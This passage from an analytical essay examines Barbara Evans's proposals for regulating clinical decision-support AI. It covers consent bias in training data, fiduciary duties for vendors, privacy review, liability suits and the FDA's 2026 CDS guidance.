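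Evans quotes Mark Rothstein and Abigail Shoben's (2013) view that claims about consent bias are "overstated", and replies that such dismissals no longer work when biased training data can widen disparities in care. That reply explains why the bias would matter but not how large it is, so a defender of consent still has a fairly good argument. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* says consent bias occurs only when the people who agree are unrepresentative *and* this makes the results false or misleading, and it cites consent rules that had this effect and others that didn't. Most of the studies above establish only that people who consent differ from those who don't.

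Still, at least one study seems to meet the stricter test. In *The impact of consent on observational research*, Macleod and Watt (2008) reexamined their data on the care of affluent and deprived women with breast cancer, which they had collected without needing consent to read the records. When they kept only the women who later agreed to join a questionnaire study, the data included nobody whose cancer was advanced at diagnosis. A tool trained on the smaller data set would have had no examples of the patients in most danger.

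Researchers can sometimes correct for people missing from the data by giving more weight to the underrepresented patients they do have. *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures*, a Dutch study of leftover tissue, concluded that this isn't possible because the direction of the bias changes from study to study. That is too pessimistic for a hospital that knows the age, language and diagnoses of all its patients. But weighting doesn't help if the data include no women with advanced cancer, for example, and the hospital must be allowed to look at the records of people who refused consent. In Geneva, the hospital's data protection policy required Bosmani and colleagues to leave patients who had actively refused out of their comparison.

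None of these consent studies measured the effect on an AI tool. A researcher would have to train one model on everybody's records and another on only the consenters' records, then compare their advice for the patients who hadn't consented. Evans cites no such experiment. She mostly presents the link as a question that deserves research, though her conclusions about consent are firmer.

### A worked example with invented numbers

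Suppose a hospital has records for 10,000 patients, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. It asks all of them for permission to train a CDS tool on their records, and 70% of group A and 40% of group B agree. Suppose also that another 1,000 people in group B needed care but never received it.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who need care | 8,000 | 3,000 | 27.3% |
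| People with records | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| People who consent | 5,600 | 800 | 12.5% |

The consent rule cuts group B's share of the records from 20% to 12.5% because its members consent less often than group A's. Dropping the rule would restore the 20% but would not add the 1,000 people who have no records, so group B would still fall short of its true share of 27.3%. Persuading group B to consent as often as group A would also restore the 20%, though with 1,400 group B records instead of 2,000.

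A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean worse predictions. If the illness looks the same in both groups, group A's records provide most of the information needed to make predictions for group B. Even if it looks different, 800 records may be plenty for a common condition. Evans's argument is stronger when it rests on the number of records, which often matters more than the share. For a complication that affects one patient in 200, group B's 2,000 records would contain about ten cases and its 800 would contain about four, which is very little to learn from.

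It also matters which members of group B are missing. If the 800 are a fair sample of the 2,000, the tool's advice for group B will be less precise but not systematically wrong. If the sickest people stayed out, as in the breast cancer data, the tool could be badly wrong about them even if group B made up its full 20% of the training data. A developer who reports only each group's share of the training data hasn't shown that the tool works for every group. It would be more useful to measure the tool's errors in each group, including among patients who didn't consent.

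### Safety, equity and reasons to refuse

Evans objects that the Blueprint's permission rule undercuts two of its other aims. Making systems safe and effective requires broad access to good data, both to build them and to check how they perform afterwards. Protecting people from discrimination also requires inclusive data, because nobody can show that a tool fails a group if the data leave that group out. Evans argues that in a field with well-documented selection bias, asking each person for permission could make the software less safe and less fair.

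The conflict is real, but there are options between a strict consent rule and no consent at all. In Geneva, 64% of the patients never answered and only 6% refused. Under an opt-out rule, which allows the use of records unless the patient objects, the hospital could have included the patients who didn't answer and still respected every refusal. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a randomized trial that compared opt-in and opt-out approaches in a study of angina, a form of chest pain, that required a clinic visit. Half of the opt-out group came, compared with 38% of the opt-in group. The opt-out group was also in poorer health, so the researchers reached patients they would otherwise have missed. But patients who don't reply haven't necessarily agreed. The Geneva hospital first sent its letter in French, and some of those who didn't reply may not have been able to read it.

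Some patients who refuse to share their data have good reasons. Evans says that sharing is riskier for some groups than for others. An immigrant may face deportation if the records leak to the immigration authorities. A woman may face prosecution over gynecological care since *Dobbs*, the 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. Evans uses these risks to argue against consent rules, because patients who refuse are left out of the training data and get worse software. But using their records without asking would leave them facing the same risks, with no say in whether to take them.

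Evans's answer depends partly on who benefits from sharing data. Bioethicists traditionally describe people who contribute data to research as altruists, and warn them not to expect any benefit for themselves. Evans thinks this doesn't hold for medical AI, since a tool works better for the kinds of people in its training data. But this benefit hardly depends on any one person's record. Evans notes that a patient can benefit "virtually", through the records of people like her. An undocumented woman, for example, gets almost the same tool whether or not her own record is among the thousands used, while a leak could get her deported. She can rationally refuse to share her record, even though the tool gets worse for her whole group if everyone in it does the same.

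Evans asks whether, once persuasion has failed, it can be right to respect patients' refusals and then build software that might kill the people who refused. The question is fair, but her answer would be easier to accept if the law reliably kept medical records from the police and immigration officers. The federal limit on disclosures about reproductive care lasted about a year before a court struck it down. Patients who can't refuse and don't trust the remaining protections may stay away from the clinic, so they would go untreated and leave no record for anyone to learn from.

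## What does Evans propose instead, and how have others responded?

*Rules for robots* ends with a call for "gap-filling reforms" to the laws on handling clinical data, but Evans says little there about what they should be. The companion article, *The HIPAA Privacy Rule at Age 25*, lists specific measures for US states. HIPAA sets only a minimum, so a state can pass stricter rules without waiting for Congress.

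Evans holds that using records without consent isn't wrong in itself, but is acceptable only together with these stronger protections. Evans would therefore reject a state's decision to open its hospitals' records to developers and put off the protections.

### Duties for the companies that train the tools

Evans's central reform would place strong fiduciary duties on everyone who controls a CDS tool, whether a researcher, a vendor or a hospital. At a minimum, these duties would restrict reusing the data, sharing it, and identifying the people it came from. The change would affect vendors most, because doctors' traditional duties mostly don't apply to them.

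A state could make hospitals write these limits into their contracts with software firms, and let patients sue to enforce those contracts even though they didn't sign them. Or it could amend its medical records law so that anyone who receives identifiable records from a hospital owes the same duties as a doctor. Amending the law seems simpler, and wouldn't depend on how well each hospital's lawyers write their contracts. But Evans would also use the contracts to stop firms from stripping out the identifiers and using the data for something else, so an amended law would need to ban this too.

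HHS told Congress in 1997 that patients needed a right to sue, but HHS could not create one itself. Even if patients had that right, they would probably find it hard to use. Rosa may never learn that a vendor reused her record, and if she did, she would struggle to show how it harmed her. A fixed sum for each violation, which some privacy laws provide, would help.

The best-known attack on information fiduciaries is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen. They argued that the directors of companies like Facebook already owe duties to shareholders, who profit when the company exploits its users' data, so a duty of loyalty to users would either conflict with those duties or mean very little. Doctors, by contrast, don't usually earn their living by working against their patients. Khan and Pozen also feared that the idea would distract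 lawmakers from changing the companies' business models.

This objection is weaker against a CDS vendor, which sells software to hospitals and doesn't need to sell advertisers access to patients. But a vendor does have a reason to reuse records in its other products. Evans's specific limits address that better than a general duty of loyalty would, because directors can obey a ban on reuse without betraying shareholders, just as they obey pollution laws. So the proposal holds up fairly well against the objection, but mostly as ordinary regulation, and calling it "fiduciary" adds little.

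### Measuring privacy risk, and who should judge it

Many hospitals protect shared records by deleting a fixed list of identifying details, a method known as safe harbor de-identification. Evans thinks this method protects people weakly, but she wouldn't ban it immediately. She suggests that states could start by requiring anyone who relies on it to estimate the numerical probability that patients could be re-identified. Over time, states could require methods that give measurable guarantees, without naming particular techniques.

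Such an estimate is useful mainly as a first step, because its accuracy depends on assumptions about what an attacker already knows. It also measures only the danger that Evans thinks privacy law overemphasizes. Researchers have found other kinds of attack, such as testing whether a model was trained on a particular person's record.

Evans grants that the stronger methods can make software less accurate, and wants states to set up a procedure for approving such trade-offs. Some of these methods add random noise so that no single record stands out. The noise hardly matters if a thousand patients had a complication, but if only ten people in a small group had it, the noise may hide whatever the tool could have learned about them. The software could therefore lose the most accuracy for the patients Evans most wants to include, and a state should make developers check for this before it approves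 a trade-off.

Evans also wants to change who reviews requests for data. She says institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people, regularly block sharing that HIPAA allows. In one FDA drug-safety study that Congress had authorized, hospital boards demanded a patient's signature in seven cases, though no regulation required it. Seven cases are weak evidence of a general pattern, but Evans also cites a 2009 Institute of Medicine report that found many boards interpreted the Privacy Rule very conservatively. In 2011, the federal office that oversees the boards wrote that it wasn't clear their members had the right expertise in data protection. Since January 2019, federal research rules have exempted many secondary uses that HIPAA already regulates.

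Evans proposes that any board deciding on access to such data have a majority of specialists in privacy and data security who also know statistics. Evans accepts that these specialists are expensive and that some hospitals might stop involving their boards. A bigger problem is that specialists can estimate how likely a leak is but have no special insight into whether an undocumented patient should have to bear that risk. Patients or their advocates could address that question from the remaining seats, but the specialists could always outvote them.

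Making fewer copies of the data can also lower the risk. Evans points to the Sentinel System, which the FDA built to study drug safety. Hospitals and insurers in the system keep their own records and run the FDA's queries on them locally. Over time, it has included data on about 230 million patients, far more than the 100 million Congress asked for. A state could appoint an agency to run a similar network for medical AI. Evans concedes that Sentinel itself wouldn't be suitable, because it relies heavily on insurance claims, which are a poor source for training and leave out people without insurance.

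### Warning patients about the risks of refusing

When hospitals do ask for consent, Evans wants them to tell patients about the risks of refusing, just as researchers have long had to disclose the risks of taking part in a study. For CDS tools, Evans argues, "non-consent is an act of self-harm", because software trained without data from people like you may give your doctor bad advice.

The worry is that such a warning would coerce sick people into agreeing. Evans replies that coercion means threatening someone with harm to make them comply, and that researchers who describe consent bias aren't threatening anybody, since the bias results from many patients' separate decisions. She admits that the distinction is fine and asks funders, regulators and bioethicists to develop policies on it.

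Evans's reply works for coercion in this narrow sense, but the federal rule she quotes requires researchers to minimize "coercion or undue influence", and she doesn't address undue influence. A frightened patient who hears from hospital staff that refusing could hurt her may feel undue influence even if no one threatens her. Developers aren't bystanders, because they decide whether to release a tool that works badly for the groups missing from its data.

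"Self-harm" is also misleading, because one person's refusal hardly changes the tool. An accurate warning would have to include that fact, and it probably wouldn't change many minds.

### When may researchers skip consent?

HIPAA already lets a board waive consent for research that meets certain criteria. Evans proposes that states add a public-benefit test. A legislature or another accountable public body would decide which kinds of research qualify. A state might reserve waivers for projects that aim to include patients of different races, genders and incomes. It might also require reasonable prices, tests on diverse patients, and contracts without "gag clauses", which stop hospitals from talking about problems with the software. Researchers who won't disclose their aims, methods and results would have to get their data some other way.

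Evans compares the test to the limits on eminent domain, the government's power to take property for public use if it pays the owner. Patients would get no payment, because one record among so many is worth pennies, but they would be assured that the research serves a public purpose. The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) the US Supreme Court accepted a private redevelopment plan as public use and let a city take people's homes for it. Almost any medical software could pass a public-use test that vague, so the specific conditions on Evans's list matter more than the general idea of public purpose.

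Developers might also be able to avoid the test, because it would apply only to research waivers. If a state also defined training as treatment, as Evans suggests, a developer working with a hospital would presumably choose that pathway instead. A state that wanted both reforms would have to apply the public-benefit conditions to all training on patient records.

### Lawsuits over tools that fail some patients

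Evans also wants patients to be able to sue when a tool injures them, an idea that builds on a chapter by Evans and Pasquale (2022), *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*. An injured patient could sue over a defective design if the company sold the tool for general clinical use but trained it on data that left out many of the patients who would rely on it. The patient could also sue if the company failed to warn that the tool was unreliable for people like them.

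This would give companies a reason to look for gaps in their data, whatever caused them. It might not cover other kinds of mistakes. For example, the tool that used spending to measure sickness had plenty of Black patients in its data but still measured their sickness inaccurately.

Evans says that by regulating software as a device, the FDA in effect classifies it as a medical product and not an information service, which helps make product liability suits possible. Evans also says that state lawsuits could cover tools the FDA doesn't oversee. But state courts or legislatures would have to treat those tools as products too, and a company would surely argue that its software only gives doctors information.

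### Four ways to think about safety

"Rules for Robots" (2023) proposes no scheme for FDA review or for software that keeps learning after its release. Evans later took up safety with two physicians, Azra Bihorac of the University of Florida and Eric Rosenthal of Harvard, who leads the CHoRUS data project. In *Reconceiving Safety Regulation for AI and ML Medical Software*, Evans, Rosenthal and Bihorac (2026) argue that two old regulatory models have dominated policy since 2013 without producing effective rules, and they add two more.

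**Medical device.** Regulators treat the software like any other device and try to make the product itself safe. For Rosa's tool, they would test how often it spots a clot and how often it raises a false alarm. Evans and colleagues object that this neglects everyone else who keeps patients safe, including nurses, administrators and the state boards that license doctors. An accurate tool can still do harm if a hospital gives its doctors no time to question it.

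**A human-machine system with slack.** Here the regulator's job is to encourage "slack", meaning buffers and checks that let people step in when the software goes wrong. A hospital might have a pharmacist confirm the dose of Rosa's blood thinner, or keep enough staff on duty that a doctor has time to stop and disagree with the software. *Flight rules for clinical AI* draws on the history of automation in aviation and similarly treats safety as a property of the human-AI team. It calls for defined skills and explicit ways to recover when the AI fails. Evans and colleagues think the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 favored this model but that nobody has implemented it successfully. One likely reason is that slack costs money, and hospitals often buy software to save staff time.

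**Corporate practice of medicine.** Many states have an old doctrine that stops companies from practicing medicine or controlling doctors' medical decisions. Evans and colleagues use it to describe the danger that a software developer might override or corrupt a doctor's judgment. This happened with Practice Fusion, a medical records company that admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker in return for alerts that promoted opioids to doctors. In 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle US investigations. If the software worked as designed, a test for malfunctions would have missed the problem. A regulator using this model would need to know who pays the developer and who chooses what the tool recommends.

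The doctrine would give state medical boards a larger role, but they can act only on what they know about. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* (2026) describes a Utah pilot in which Doctronic's chatbot evaluates patients and recommends prescription renewals for nearly 200 drugs. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension and said it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. The chatbot isn't a CDS tool, since the state planned to phase out doctors' review of each case, but a board could just as easily fail to hear about software that a hospital buys.

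**"Colonizing" agents.** The last model likens AI tools to intelligent agents colonizing the health care system and threatening the patients and staff already there. Evans and colleagues say that protecting the culture and values of medicine may require reforms that go far beyond reusing old rules. The metaphor fits one kind of slow harm. A hospital that has relied on a tool for ten years may have no doctors left who can work well without it, even though no one chose this outcome.

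Otherwise the metaphor seems likely to mislead. Colonists have purposes of their own, whereas hospitals choose their software and companies profit from it. Talk of colonizing agents comes close to the homunculus fallacy that Balkin warned against and may draw attention away from the companies. The metaphor also fits badly with the same three authors' earlier work, *The Challenges of Regulating Information as Medicine* (Evans, Bihorac and Rosenthal, 2024), which argued against "AI exceptionalism", the view that AI poses unique risks that call for urgent new regulation.

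### What the FDA regulates now

A CDS tool comes under the FDA's device rules only if the law counts it as a device. The Cures Act takes some decision support software out of that category, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of the Act. Two law firms' summaries, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), discuss the four criteria. To escape the device rules, software must meet all of them:

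- It does not analyze medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a practice guideline.
- It gives health professionals recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, or supports such recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

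The requirement for independent review is the hardest one for AI to meet. A doctor can check a rule that a swollen leg and shortness of breath suggest a clot, but can't check a neural network's millions of numbers in the same way. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, had already asked whether such software could provide explanations a doctor understands. Six years later, Evans and colleagues thought the FDA still had not successfully addressed the question.

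They also thought that the FDA's 2022 guidance had departed from the way Congress divided oversight between the agency and the medical profession. In their view, the First Amendment limits the FDA's power over information, and the agency can't avoid those limits just by calling information a product. This argument complicates Evans's plan for lawsuits, which works best if courts call the software a product. The two positions are compatible, because compensating an injured patient is different from requiring approval before a company may offer advice. But a vendor's lawyers would certainly quote one against the other.

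On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance with a looser version. Under the old one, a tool that gave a doctor a single recommendation instead of several options was generally a device. The FDA is now more lenient when only one option is clinically appropriate. Its commissioner said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the agency made changes of this size without seeking public comment. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, responded that research has to keep up now that the FDA has relaxed key requirements.

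The revision moves partway toward the smaller FDA role that Evans and colleagues seem to want. But it doesn't give hospitals any spare capacity, and it may make injured patients' lawsuits harder to win by moving tools out of the device category.

A separate policy allows tools that remain devices to change after release. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a company describe planned changes to its AI software, how it will test them, and what risks they carry. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

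This could help the patients Evans worries about, because a company could plan to retrain its tool as it gains records from hospitals it had missed. But retraining can also make a tool worse for one group while its average score improves. Evans and colleagues raise the related problem that a tool's performance may vary quite a bit from one person's data to another's, and they ask whether such tools are really custom devices. A good plan would therefore require the company to test every update separately for each group of patients. None of this applies to a CDS tool that meets the four criteria, because a company can retrain it without asking the FDA.

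Other writers on FDA policy disagree about how much needs to change. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, complains that the FDA assesses neural networks with billions of parameters through pathways it designed for catheters and leg braces. Evans and colleagues make a similar complaint about the device model. But Kim's title suggests rebuilding the FDA's rules, while Evans and colleagues want to share the work with doctors and state boards. The Paragon Health Institute (2024), a think tank, prefers a "non-disruptive" approach. It objects to broad rules that lump different technologies together as "AI" and ignore existing safeguards for devices and health information. Evans also dislikes broad rules but has less faith in those safeguards.
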